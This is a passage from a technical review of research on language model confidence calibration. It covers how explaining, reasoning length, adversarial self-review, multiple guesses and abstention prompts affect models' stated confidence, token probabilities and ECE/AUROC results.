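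Their "self-probing" prompt put the question and the model's answer into a new chat session and asked the model to reason briefly, then say how likely the answer was to be correct. On GPT-4 it beat the baseline more consistently than any other prompt, though ranking remained weak with every prompt they tried. The improvement may have come from moving the answer out of the model's own turn and into the user's message, rather than from the reasoning. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, six open models rated an answer 18 percentage points higher on average when it appeared in the model's own turn than when it appeared in the user's message. Three of the four options the models rated in that experiment were wrong, so lower ratings would have improved calibration there even if ranking did not improve.

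The gain was much larger when Xiong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write five chains of thought for each question and used the agreement between the five answers as the confidence. AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.93 on GSM8K and from 0.56 to 0.73 on average over the five sets.

### How an explanation can raise confidence

Stated ratings near 100% have little room to rise, so token probability shows more clearly how explaining affects confidence. In *Multiple Choice Questions*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) gave more than 15,000 questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, to seven models, including GPT-4o and several open models with 7 to 11 billion parameters. They asked for only the letter of the answer in one prompt, and for at least three steps of reasoning before the letter in the other. They then measured the probability of the letter each model chose, without asking any model to state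 its confidence.

Reasoning raised the average probability of the chosen letter in all seven models, and more so when the answer was wrong. Some of the overall rise could reflect better answers, so Fu and colleagues also looked only at questions where a model chose the same letter with and without reasoning, which keeps accuracy the same. ECE still rose in all seven models, from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o. Across all questions, GPT-4o's ECE fell from 0.13 to 0.11 because its better answers outweighed its higher confidence.

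The way models generate text can explain much of this. If *e* is an explanation the model might write, the overall probability of answer *a* to question *q* is an average over explanations:

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_e P(e \mid q)\,P(a \mid q, e)$$

Suppose six in ten of the explanations a model might write support answer B and the rest support C, and each explanation makes the answer it supports 99% likely and the other 1%. Averaged over all the explanations, the probability of B is about 60%. But the model writes only one explanation, and then gives 99% to the answer it supports. If B is right, the model is wrong four times in ten, with 99% confidence each time.

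This is evidence that explaining can commit a model to an answer, but it doesn't establish that confidence gets worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Right answers already had higher probabilities than wrong ones, so they had less room to rise. Fu and colleagues also describe a wrong answer that got 94% after coherent but mistaken reasoning, while answers after correct reasoning typically got more than 99%. Although 94% is far too high for a wrong answer, the gap could still help rank answers.

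If a single explanation hides the model's uncertainty, sampling several should reveal some of it. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) supports this in models that read images. Across 16 combinations of model and question set, reasoning worsened the calibration of token probability in most cases but improved the calibration of agreement among sampled answers in all 16. Of the three measures compared, token probability was the best calibrated in 13 combinations without reasoning, while agreement was the best calibrated in 13 with reasoning.

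Some evidence suggests that stated confidence can rise in the same way. Pawitan and Holmes (2025), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and Mistral Large 2 to answer questions directly and then think again. On questions about cause and effect, GPT-4o's accuracy was 67% both times, but the share of its answers rated 95 or higher rose from 40% to 66%. Mistral's share fell from 86% to 78%, so the effect did not hold for every model. On a set of logic questions, the two GPT models rated every answer 100, so their confidence could not rise. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) also found that longer chains of thought could raise confidence faster than accuracy, though only in small models on questions with built-in traps.

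Rating its confidence may make a model stick to its answer. Pawitan and Holmes asked Mistral to think again about its answers to the cause-and-effect questions. It kept 13% of them when asked straight after answering, and 98% when asked after it had rated its confidence. They also worded the two requests differently, so the rating may not account for the whole difference.

### Rating before answering

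If giving an answer first raises a model's confidence rating, asking for the rating first should help. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* with a method they call answer-free confidence estimation. They showed a model ten questions and asked how many it could answer correctly, then asked for the answers in a separate prompt. The questions covered physics, chemistry and biology at high-school, college and expert level.

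In the closest control, the model answered ten questions and then estimated how many it had got right. With a more common prompt, it answered each question and rated its confidence in that answer. The table gives the average ECE over the nine combinations of subject and level.

| Model | Answer and rating for each question | Answer ten, then estimate | Estimate before answering |
|---|---|---|---|
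| Llama 3 70B | 0.270 | 0.247 | 0.145 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.332 | 0.387 | 0.138 |
| GPT-4o | 0.232 | 0.179 | 0.132 |

These averages are calculated from the individual results because the published table swaps the averages for Claude 3 and GPT-4o. Claude 3's ECE therefore fell by 58.4%, the reduction the paper attributes to GPT-4o, while GPT-4o's fell by about 43%.

Accuracy was similar under all three prompts, so better answers don't explain the improvement. Much of it came from lower estimates. On college biology, where Llama 3 got about 90% right, estimating before answering raised its ECE from 0.05 to 0.17 because the model became underconfident. Llama 3 and Claude 3 gave fairly similar estimates for easy and hard questions, and only GPT-4o's estimates clearly followed difficulty better. Xu and colleagues got only one estimate for each block of ten questions, so their results can't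 show whether the method better distinguishes individual right answers from wrong ones.

On 100 short factual questions from SimpleQA, GPT-4o's average confidence was 87% with the usual prompt and 25% with a new prompt that had it estimate first. Its accuracy was 31% and 36%, respectively. The gap between average confidence and accuracy therefore shrank from 56 points to 11, which is a large improvement. However, the reported expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.06 for the new prompt must be a mistake, since ECE can't be smaller than that gap.

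*CALIBER* (2026) points out that a model's confidence before reasoning concerns whether it can solve the question, while its confidence afterwards concerns whether a particular answer is right. A model that solves 60% of a type of problem would be calibrated if it said 60% before each one. After answering, it should be able to give more accurate estimates by noticing which of its solutions failed a check.

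Solving a problem first only sometimes improves newer models' confidence ratings. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated their confidence before and after solving problems, and the later ratings were often better calibrated and better at separating correct answers from wrong ones. On logic problems, though, Claude's later ratings were worse on both measures, with calibration error (ECE) rising from 0.341 to 0.472 and AUROC falling from 0.767 to 0.695.

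### Asking for reasons against the answer

An ordinary explanation mostly gives reasons why an answer is right. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of asking for reasons it might be wrong, using 100 software tasks. Three models wrote code changes, and a fresh copy of each model reviewed that model's changes and estimated the chance that they worked. The standard prompt asked for a review and an estimate, while the adversarial prompt told the reviewer to look for bugs, edge cases and gaps before estimating.

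| Model | Changes that worked | ECE, standard → adversarial | AUROC, standard → adversarial | Fall in estimate when the change worked | Fall in estimate when it failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 0.42 → 0.30 | 0.58 → 0.55 | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 0.66 → 0.53 | 0.51 → 0.57 | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 0.37 → 0.24 | 0.55 → 0.64 | 8 points | 16 points |

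ECE fell for all three models, but for different reasons, as the last two columns show. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by almost the same amount whether the code worked or not, so looking for bugs made it more cautious without helping it find the failures. Rescaling alone brought the ECE of its standard estimates down to 0.01. Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more for code that failed, as they should if the search turned up real evidence. With only 100 tasks, though, neither difference was statistically significant.

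One case shows how looking for faults can help. A change was meant to add an identifier to the results of a library catalogue search. The standard reviewer saw a plausible one-line edit and rated its confidence in the change at 85%. The adversarial reviewer found that another part of the code would still leave the identifier out, and rated its confidence at 25%. The change did fail. But the adversarial reviewers took about 23 steps per task, compared with 13 for the standard ones, so the extra checking may matter as much as the request to find faults.

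Kaddour and colleagues also asked the models to estimate their chance of success before any code existed. For all three models, these early estimates ranked successes above failures slightly better than the standard reviews did, but again the differences could have been due to chance. Asking early did not reliably lower the estimates. Gemini's average was 99% before the work and 77% after it.

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), the models usually became 10 to 11 points more confident of winning as the debate went on. When they were prompted to consider why their opponent could win, their confidence rose only 3 points, from 67% to 70%. Only one side can win, so their average confidence should be about 50%, and the prompt did little to reduce their initial overconfidence.

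Criticism from another model may not lower a model's confidence. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two reasoning models debated questions about cause and effect, and a model that defended its answer did not become less confident in it. A model that switched to its opponent's answer was often more confident in that answer than it had been in its own. The debates did, however, correct 577 wrong answers that the first speaker had given with more than 90% confidence.

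## Experiments on models trained to reason at length

In most of the experiments so far, models explained their answers only because the prompt told them to, and often briefly. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write a long chain of thought by default, often including checks, alternative answers and changes of approach that a one-sentence justification leaves out. If explaining can give a model evidence about its answer, the effect should be easier to see in these models.

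In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary chat models built on the same four underlying models, all with about 32 billion parameters. They used 1,000 questions from each of six sets. Two were the factual sets TriviaQA and NonambigQA, whose questions have one clear answer, and the other four were math and non-math questions from two hard multiple-choice tests, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. Every model got the same prompt, which asked it to reason step by step, assess its confidence, and pick one of ten classes from "Almost no chance" (0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0). The ordinary models therefore wrote a chain of thought too, but it was shorter and more direct.

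In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning models did better on every measure counted. The factual questions are the most informative. Long reasoning hardly helps a model recall a fact, so better answers can't explain the better confidence ratings on those questions.

| Ordinary → reasoning model | TriviaQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | NonambigQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
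| Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill-Qwen | 72% → 73% | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 | 52% → 49% | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.720 → 0.749 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 81% → 82% | 0.084 → 0.029 | 0.675 → 0.777 | 64% → 57% | 0.246 → 0.209 | 0.643 → 0.721 |
| EXAONE 3.5 → EXAONE Deep | 72% → 69% | 0.130 → 0.104 | 0.749 → 0.763 | 51% → 45% | 0.302 → 0.288 | 0.721 → 0.743 |

On NonambigQA, GLM-Z1 was 7 points less accurate than GLM-4 but had a lower ECE, so its average confidence must have been more than 7 points lower. Adding accuracy and ECE suggests that it was about 78%, compared with about 89% for GLM-4. But GPT-3.5's ratings hardly changed when Xiong and colleagues asked it to reason. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 put more than 80% of its answers in the top two confidence classes. R1-Distill-Qwen used a wider range, though it rarely gave a rating below 55%.

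The count of 33 leaves out ECE on the four reasoning-heavy sets, and including it gives 32. The tables also probably contain an error, because QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode have identical scores to three decimal places on all six sets, which two different models would almost never produce. Leaving out one of them gives 26 of 30, so the overall result still holds.

How much the ranking improved depended on the rating scale. With the ten classes, R1-Distill-Qwen's small advantage in AUROC on TriviaQA disappeared when it sampled its answers at the recommended temperature (0.767 against 0.769 for Qwen2.5). When the models gave a bare number, the reasoning model had a higher AUROC in all four families on both factual sets, by 0.05 to 0.15. But on NonambigQA, ECE improved in only one of the four families, and GLM-Z1's was clearly worse than GLM-4's (0.306 against 0.217).

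### What in the reasoning helps

Yoon and colleagues stopped each chain of thought at every tenth of its length and had the model answer and rate its confidence at each point. For the reasoning models, most calibration measures improved steadily as the chain went on. The ordinary models showed no consistent trend, and on NonambigQA their Brier scores were best before they had reasoned.

In one example, R1-Distill-Qwen had to name the Athenian reformer who set up the council of 500. It gave the correct answer, Cleisthenes, at every point in its chain of thought. Its confidence rose when it recalled that Cleisthenes created the council, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again when it rejected him.

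To find out which parts of the reasoning chain mattered, the researchers used GPT-4.1 to edit R1-Distill-Qwen's chains, then had R1-Distill-Qwen answer and rate its confidence from the edited text.

| Chain of thought | TriviaQA: ECE, AUROC | NonambigQA: ECE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042, 0.782 | 0.195, 0.749 |
| Without the assessment of confidence | 0.063, 0.763 | 0.187, 0.718 |
| Without hedges such as "I think" | 0.109, 0.837 | 0.262, 0.784 |
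| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161, 0.734 | 0.341, 0.728 |
| No chain of thought | 0.150, 0.689 | 0.359, 0.618 |

Removing the alternatives and backtracking hurt calibration most, returning ECE to about its level with no reasoning. Removing the explicit assessment of confidence made little difference, so thinking about the question seems to matter more than thinking about confidence. Removing hedges made the model more overconfident, but its confidence then separated right answers from wrong ones better. On TriviaQA without hedges, it gave almost every answer a confidence of 95% or 65%, and the 95% answers were mostly right.

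However, the edits changed the content of the reasoning as well as its style. GPT-4.1 removed alternatives and backtracking by keeping only the text that supported the final answer, so a higher rating was a reasonable response to one-sided evidence. Removing hedges could also change a claim. In a published example about the Danish Order of the Elephant, R1-Distill-Qwen wrote that it didn't recall any Swedish or Norwegian order with that name, and the edited version stated that there were none. GPT-4.1's own knowledge may have affected some of these edits.

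Ordinary models can also benefit from this style of reasoning. Before each question, Yoon and colleagues showed three such models the same kind of prompt, containing three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning chains. ECE and AUROC improved for all three models on both factual datasets. On TriviaQA, for example, GLM-4's ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796, while its accuracy rose by less than two points.

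The baseline in that comparison was a two-turn prompt, which was usually worse than the single prompt in the main experiment. Compared with the single prompt, GLM-4's improvement on TriviaQA is smaller but substantial (ECE from 0.084 to 0.029, AUROC from 0.675 to 0.796), while Qwen2.5's AUROC on NonambigQA falls from 0.720 to 0.696. The baseline also had no examples, so some of the gain could come from seeing any worked example. Still, this is some of the better evidence that changing how a model explains can improve its ratings.

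### How much reasoning is enough

In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) varied the length of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning on 270 questions about facts and math. They cut the reasoning off when it reached a set length. If the model stopped early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue.

They compared its stated confidence with semantic entropy, a relative of sampled agreement. The model gave ten short answers without reasoning, and GPT-4o-mini grouped them by meaning. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group *k*, the entropy is

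$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Ten matching answers give zero, and more disagreement gives a higher value.

| Questions | Method | Tokens per question | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Rating without reasoning | 16 | 51% | 0.66 |
| Facts | Rating after reasoning | 223 | 53% | 0.84 |
| Facts | Entropy of ten answers | 177 | 47% | 0.89 |
| Math | Rating without reasoning | 15 | 27% | 0.59 |
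| Math | Rating after reasoning | 222 | 56% | 0.73 |
| Math | Entropy of ten answers | 241 | 25% | 0.86 |

On factual questions, about 200 tokens of reasoning made the confidence ratings much better at separating right answers from wrong ones, though accuracy barely changed. Across all the questions, average confidence in wrong answers fell to about 80%, while confidence in right ones stayed near 95%.

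Podolak and Verma conclude that R1-Distill-Qwen's confidence rating summarizes the alternatives it has written down, and that the model has no hidden measure of confidence to report. To test this, they had GPT-4o-mini predict R1-Distill-Qwen's answer from the chain of thought alone. With about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, GPT-4o-mini's uncertainty separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as R1-Distill-Qwen's own rating (AUROC 0.841 versus 0.851).

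That result supports the idea that the chain contains much of the useful information, but the conclusion is too strong. The two measures correlated at only 0.57, and GPT-4o-mini may have used its own knowledge of the questions. The ten short answers involved no reasoning, yet their entropy predicted errors well. The model's output distribution therefore held information about its uncertainty before it reasoned, even if its stated confidence didn't reflect that information.

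More reasoning doesn't keep helping indefinitely. When Yoon and colleagues added "Wait" to chains that were already complete, calibration did not reliably improve further.

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, found that extra reasoning could make stated confidence worse. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini, which often stated confidence above 85% in wrong answers. For Claude and o3-mini, they compared low, medium and high amounts of reasoning. On GPQA, the set of hard science questions, going from low to high raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly, and ECE rose more than accuracy did.

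Mei and colleagues also looked at questions that a model got wrong at every level of reasoning. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so ECE is the average confidence in wrong answers. That average rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. This is direct evidence that longer reasoning can strengthen a model's confidence in a mistake. But they did not measure AUROC, and confidence in right answers may have risen more. They also did not compare reasoning models with ordinary ones, so their results are compatible with Yoon and colleagues' finding that reasoning models are better calibrated.

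Asking these models to explain themselves made little difference because they already reason by default. Averaged over the four models, prompts that asked for step-by-step analysis or a rating for each step gave about the same accuracy and calibration as a plain request for an answer and a rating. Asking a fresh copy of the model to find flaws in the first copy's reasoning helped more, at least for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, but it made Claude more overconfident.

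Two other papers report that long reasoning causes overconfidence, but neither is strong evidence about a model's confidence in its own answers. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) asked models to predict how much confidence climate scientists had placed in statements from UN reports. Gemini 2.5 Flash increasingly overestimated the scientists' confidence as it reasoned more, but predicting their confidence is a different task from judging whether its own answer is right.

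The other paper, *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, used only 47 trick questions and varied the amount of reasoning for only one model, Llama 3.1 8B. It proposes that ECE first falls and then rises as reasoning gets longer. The reported values are closer to the opposite pattern: 0.044 with no reasoning, 0.104 with light, 0.050 with medium and 0.015 with heavy reasoning. These values can't be right, because average confidence exceeded accuracy by at least 24 points at every level, and ECE can't be smaller than that gap. The gap was largest with no reasoning (49 points) and smallest with heavy reasoning (24.5).

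### Why token probabilities give a different result

*The Cost of Reasoning* found that, in image-reading models, reasoning usually worsened the calibration of token probability but improved the calibration of agreement among sampled answers. This difference between confidence measures can explain much of the apparent conflict with Yoon and colleagues. Once a chain of thought settles on an answer, that answer becomes probable whether or not it is right, as in Fu and colleagues' experiment. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same bias when the chain explicitly names an answer.

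An experiment with Qwen3-VL-8B supports this explanation. The researchers took 3,900 cases in which the model's reasoning mentioned its final answer, masked each mention, and recalculated the probability of the same answer. They scored how well the probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones, with 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. The score was 0.50 without reasoning and 0.14 with it. Masking the answer raised it to 0.48, while masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. The final answers were identical in the masked and unmasked versions, so a change in accuracy can't explain the higher score.

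The same chain of thought can therefore make token probability less informative and stated confidence more informative. In the Athenian example, the repeated mentions of Cleisthenes make "Cleisthenes" a very likely next word, but the passage about Pericles still gives the model a reason to state lower confidence.

Sampled agreement avoids the problem by comparing several chains. On MathVista, a set of math questions with images, agreement's ranking score was 0.35 for the ordinary version of Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.77 for the version trained to reason, but on photographs of cat and dog breeds, the score fell from 0.53 to 0.22.

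The image study also measured self-report, but in a different way from Yoon and colleagues' ratings. The researchers asked the model whether it was confident and read the probability of "yes". Reasoning improved the ECE of this measure in 10 of 16 combinations of model and question set, including all eight with math or expert-level questions. It worsened ECE in all four combinations with everyday knowledge questions, where it also made the models less accurate. On all four question sets, the measure ranked answers worse in the version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained to reason than in the ordinary version. This could be a problem with self-report in general, or it could arise because the probability of "yes" is itself a token probability produced after reasoning. Measuring stated numbers and token probabilities on the same reasoning chains would distinguish these explanations, but neither study did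 so.

Mei and colleagues also used stated confidence, so the kind of signal can't explain why their results differ from Yoon and colleagues'. The difference seems to come from what each study compared. Yoon and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary ones, while Mei and colleagues gave reasoning models more time, including on factual questions where more time barely improved the answers.

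### Confidence before and after thinking

*CALIBER* trains models to give two ratings in one response. Before thinking, the model rates its chance of solving the question, and afterwards it rates its confidence in its answer. The target for the first rating is the share of several attempts at the question that succeed. The target for the second is 1 if this answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training uses a squared-error reward for both ratings.

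The choice of target matters most for the late rating. If its target were the share of successful attempts, right and wrong answers to the same question would have the same best rating. For the early rating, the two targets have the same expected value, and the share of successful attempts is just less noisy.

The researchers trained two models, with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, on math problems with numerical answers. The table shows the larger model's results on new math problems and on two other question sets. When a model gives two ratings, the scores are for the later one.

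| Training | Math: ECE, AUROC | GPQA: ECE, AUROC | SimpleQA: ECE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.137, 0.609 | 0.248, 0.626 | 0.887, 0.583 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.162, 0.528 | 0.400, 0.503 | 0.942, 0.506 |
| Early rating only | 0.023, 0.508 | 0.190, 0.571 | 0.756, 0.487 |
| Late rating only | 0.029, 0.807 | 0.130, 0.618 | 0.437, 0.670 |
| Both ratings | 0.022, 0.797 | 0.025, 0.731 | 0.399, 0.673 |

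On math, the model with only an early rating had a very low ECE but an AUROC near chance because, like model C in the first section, it stated roughly its average accuracy every time. Training on both ratings was hardly better than training on the late one alone. The benefit of training on both was clearer on GPQA, though another method with only a late rating came closer to matching it (an ECE of 0.090 and an AUROC of 0.733). Swapping the two targets raised the larger model's ECE from 0.022 to 0.087 on math and from 0.025 to 0.143 on GPQA, but slightly improved the smaller model's ECE on math.

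The late rating did respond to the solution, modestly and in the right direction. On the three question sets outside math, the smaller model's rating rose by an average of 5 points between the start and the end when the answer was right, and fell by 3.6 points when it was wrong.

The model rewarded only for right answers became more accurate on math, but its confidence ratings became almost useless for finding errors. The smaller model showed the same pattern, with AUROC falling from 0.644 to 0.502. Training a model to reason through problems therefore doesn't guarantee better stated confidence, even though most of Yoon and colleagues' reasoning models did show an improvement.

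### Recognizing questions that have no answer

Some questions, such as an arithmetic problem with one of its numbers removed, lack the information needed to answer them. A model should abstain or ask for the missing information. AbstentionBench, a benchmark that Kirichenko and colleagues published in 2025, combines 20 datasets to test whether models do so. It also includes questions with false premises and questions whose answers nobody knows.

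*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compares reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families, using questions from AbstentionBench and a set of incomplete math problems. Although the prompt warned that information might be missing, the reasoning models were worse at abstaining than at answering. Overall, the ordinary models were better at abstaining than at answering, a pattern that held in four of the six families. This difference could be partly because reasoning models answer more of the answerable questions correctly, which widens the gap between answering and abstaining even if they abstain as often as ordinary models.

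The reasoning models usually identified the missing information within about the first quarter of the chain, but they kept reasoning and often answered anyway. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four small models with a reward that penalized reasoning after the chain had established whether anything was missing. Abstention performance improved by 14.7% on average, chains became 44% shorter, and the models could still answer ordinary questions.

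Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, describe the same failure in Qwen3 models, which often note that a premise is missing, then invent a convenient assumption and answer anyway. They trained each model on a single unanswerable arithmetic problem to imitate a frozen copy of itself that was instructed to abstain. Ten training steps improved abstention on seven benchmarks, including ones on history and graduate-level science, and roughly halved the length of the models' reasoning on unanswerable questions. For two of the models, this worked better than training on more than a thousand examples. This little training could hardly have taught the models to detect missing premises in all these subjects, so it probably changed what they did after detecting one.

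Rewards that count only right answers, which encourage guessing, are a plausible cause. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) also rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for abstaining on unanswerable questions and correctly identifying what was missing. The model became competitive with the much larger DeepSeek-R1 on those questions and still did well on answerable ones.

Reasoning can also improve abstention. In *TRAPSBench* (2026), which tests models on questions about videos, turning on thinking improved Gemini 2.5 Flash's abstention on unanswerable questions by 4 to 13 percentage points. Giving Gemini 3.1 Pro a smaller reasoning budget barely changed its overall calibration score, but the share of its unsupported answers that described things not in the video rose from 87% to 96%.

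## Experiments that permit a guess, several guesses or no answer

A user who wants a model to express more of its uncertainty can tell it that a guess is fine, or that it may say "I don't know". The two requests can have different effects, changing which questions the model answers, how it words its answers, or the confidence rating it gives.

| Request | Example | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
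| Speculate freely | "Feel free to speculate." | Which questions get an answer, and how tentative the wording is |
| Best guess with a rating | "Give your best guess and the probability that it is correct." | Mainly the rating, since every question should get an answer |
| Several guesses with ratings | "Give your four best guesses and the probability that each is correct." | The rating, and sometimes which answer comes out on top |
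| Abstain if unsure | "Say 'I don't know' if you are unsure." | Which questions get an answer |

Abstention can improve a calibration score without improving any rating. Model A in the first section rates all ten of its answers 90% and gets six right. If it declined to answer two of the four questions it got wrong, its accuracy on the rest would be 75%, and its ECE would halve from 0.30 to 0.15. A study of abstention therefore has to count the right answers a model withholds as well as the errors it avoids.

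### Several guesses

Tian and colleagues (2023) asked for "your best guess" even in their simplest rating prompt, so their experiments can't isolate the effect of allowing a guess. They also tested the effect of requiring several guesses, by asking the model for its two or four most likely answers, each with a probability, in one reply. They scored only the answer with the highest probability. The table gives GPT-3.5's results, where AUC is the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered.

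| Guesses | TriviaQA: ECE, AUC | SciQ: ECE, AUC | TruthfulQA: ECE, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.068, 0.879 | 0.234, 0.744 | 0.389, 0.545 |
| Two | 0.050, 0.894 | 0.132, 0.766 | 0.361, 0.485 |
| Four | 0.054, 0.896 | 0.065, 0.763 | 0.203, 0.455 |

Going from one guess to four cut ECE by almost three quarters on SciQ and by about half on TruthfulQA. ECE also fell on both sets for the other four models. On TriviaQA, where the models were less overconfident to begin with, four guesses made little difference or made calibration worse. GPT-4's ECE there rose from 0.024 to 0.041.

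Tian and colleagues took the idea from psychology, where it is called "consider the opposite". Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) and Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) found that people judge better when they think about alternatives first. One explanation is that a first answer makes the evidence in its favour easier to recall. If something similar happens in a language model, writing "Canberra" and "Melbourne" next to "Sydney" could bring up facts that count against Sydney. Ratings should then fall most where the first answer is wrong.

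A more mundane explanation is that the probabilities of four different answers should add up to no more than 100%, since only one can be right. Xiong and colleagues describe the alternatives as a kind of normalization. A model that gives 20%, 10% and 5% to its other guesses has at most 65% left for its first. If it rates its first guess at 65% on every question and is right 65% of the time, its ECE is perfect but its ratings are no use for finding errors, like those of model C in the first section.

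Most of the evidence favours the less interesting explanation. On TruthfulQA, AUC fell in all five models. On SciQ, it rose slightly in two models, stayed the same in one and fell in two (from 0.776 to 0.711 in Claude 2). Some of these falls may come from worse answers, because AUC also depends on accuracy.

Temperature scaling changes the ratings but keeps their order. On SciQ, rescaling GPT-3.5's one-guess ratings reduced ECE from 0.234 to 0.084, close to the 0.065 achieved with four guesses. On TruthfulQA, rescaling did better than four guesses for every model except GPT-3.5. So lower numbers alone can produce most of the gain. Asking for four guesses still has the practical advantage of not needing questions with known answers to fit the correction.

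One result doesn't fit this pattern as well. When GPT-3.5 gave its guesses in one turn and its ratings in the next, going from one guess to two raised AUC on all three question sets, including from 0.677 to 0.768 on SciQ. The two-turn format had done poorly with one guess, so part of the gain may only have made up for that. But the alternative guesses may also have given the model some information about its errors.

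### Permission not to answer

In *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model can say when it doesn't know. They used PaLM, a Google model trained only to predict text. Each prompt contained six example questions with answers, and the researchers had replaced two of the answers with "Unknown".

When PaLM was allowed to say "Unknown", it answered 73% of the unambiguous questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, and got 60% of those right. With an ordinary prompt, it got 52% of all the questions right. Per hundred questions, the option reduced wrong answers from about 48 to 29 and right ones from 52 to 44. PaLM abstained more often on questions it would have got wrong, but Cole and colleagues found the method generally worse than the alternatives. Agreement among ten sampled answers could pick out a set of questions,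 45% of the total, on which PaLM was 80% accurate, while no version of the "Unknown" prompt got above 64%. On AmbigQA, which includes ambiguous questions and was harder for the model, PaLM said "Unknown" only 5% of the time, and its accuracy on the rest was barely higher than without the option.

The design may have made the "Unknown" option look worse than it is. The researchers chose at random which example answers to replace with "Unknown", so the examples showed the model that it could give that answer, but not that it should do so when a question was hard.

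Cole and colleagues also had PaLM write a long answer before or after the short one. On Natural Questions, putting the long answer first cut accuracy from 52% to 43%, partly because the model sometimes ran out of space. Calibration improved slightly for sampled agreement (ECE fell from 0.103 to 0.079) but became much worse for token probability (ECE rose from 0.141 to 0.42). Putting the long answer second raised the ECE of both measures. None of these experiments measured stated confidence.

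Chat models can follow a written instruction instead of examples. *Prompt-Induced Answer Abstention in LLMs*, an undated personal project, asked nine open models 247 obscure factual questions and, in one condition, told them they could leave the answer blank if unsure. Doubt replaced 17.4% of the answers that had been wrong without this permission and 9.5% of those that had been right. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 3.9 to 11.8 points, so the effect is probably real, but it is small. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss models did not clearly doubt their wrong answers more than their right ones.

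### Announcing what an answer is worth

A bare permission to abstain doesn't tell the model how unsure it has to be. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes stating a threshold and a penalty in the prompt. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tested a prompt that combines announced payoffs with two other elements. It asks for a confidence rating, and it lists five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. In the main version, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and "I don't know" earns 0.4. A model with a chance *p* of being right should then answer only if

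$$p - (1-p) > 0.4 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > 0.7$$

The payoffs exist only in the prompt, and nobody trains the model on them.

Whenever the model abstained, the researchers asked for its best guess anyway, to see whether abstaining had avoided an error or withheld a right answer. They compared the I-CALM prompt with a plain question, with ordinary permission to say "I don't know", and with a simple cutoff that kept only the answers with the highest stated confidence. They set the cutoff to keep as many answers as the model gave under the I-CALM prompt. The questions came from PopQA, which contains many facts about obscure subjects.

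| Model | Method | Questions answered | Errors among answers | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Plain question | 97% | 53% | 1% |
| | "I don't know" allowed | 29% | 22% | 53% |
| | Confidence cutoff | 56% | 32% | 18% |
| | I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Plain question | 100% | 44% | 0% |
| | "I don't know" allowed | 70% | 33% | 16% |
| | Confidence cutoff | 71% | 33% | 15% |
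| | I-CALM | 71% | 32% | 12% |
| Llama 3 8B | Plain question | 96% | 68% | 0% |
| | "I don't know" allowed | 0.2% | 12% | 99% |
| | Confidence cutoff | 45% | 57% | 36% |
| | I-CALM | 45% | 52% | 20% |

Simply telling models they could abstain affected them very differently. Llama 3 stopped answering almost entirely, and GPT-5 mini abstained on more than half of the questions it would have got right. The I-CALM prompt avoided both outcomes.

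The comparison with the cutoff is more demanding, because it tests whether the prompt picks out errors better than the model's own ratings do. Zong and colleagues score each method by adding the share of errors withheld to the share of right answers shown and subtracting one. On this score, they report that the prompt beat the cutoff by an average of 28.7%. It did 8% worse than the cutoff for GPT-5 mini, 16% better for Gemini and 78% better for Llama 3, so most of the average gain comes from Llama 3, the weakest model.

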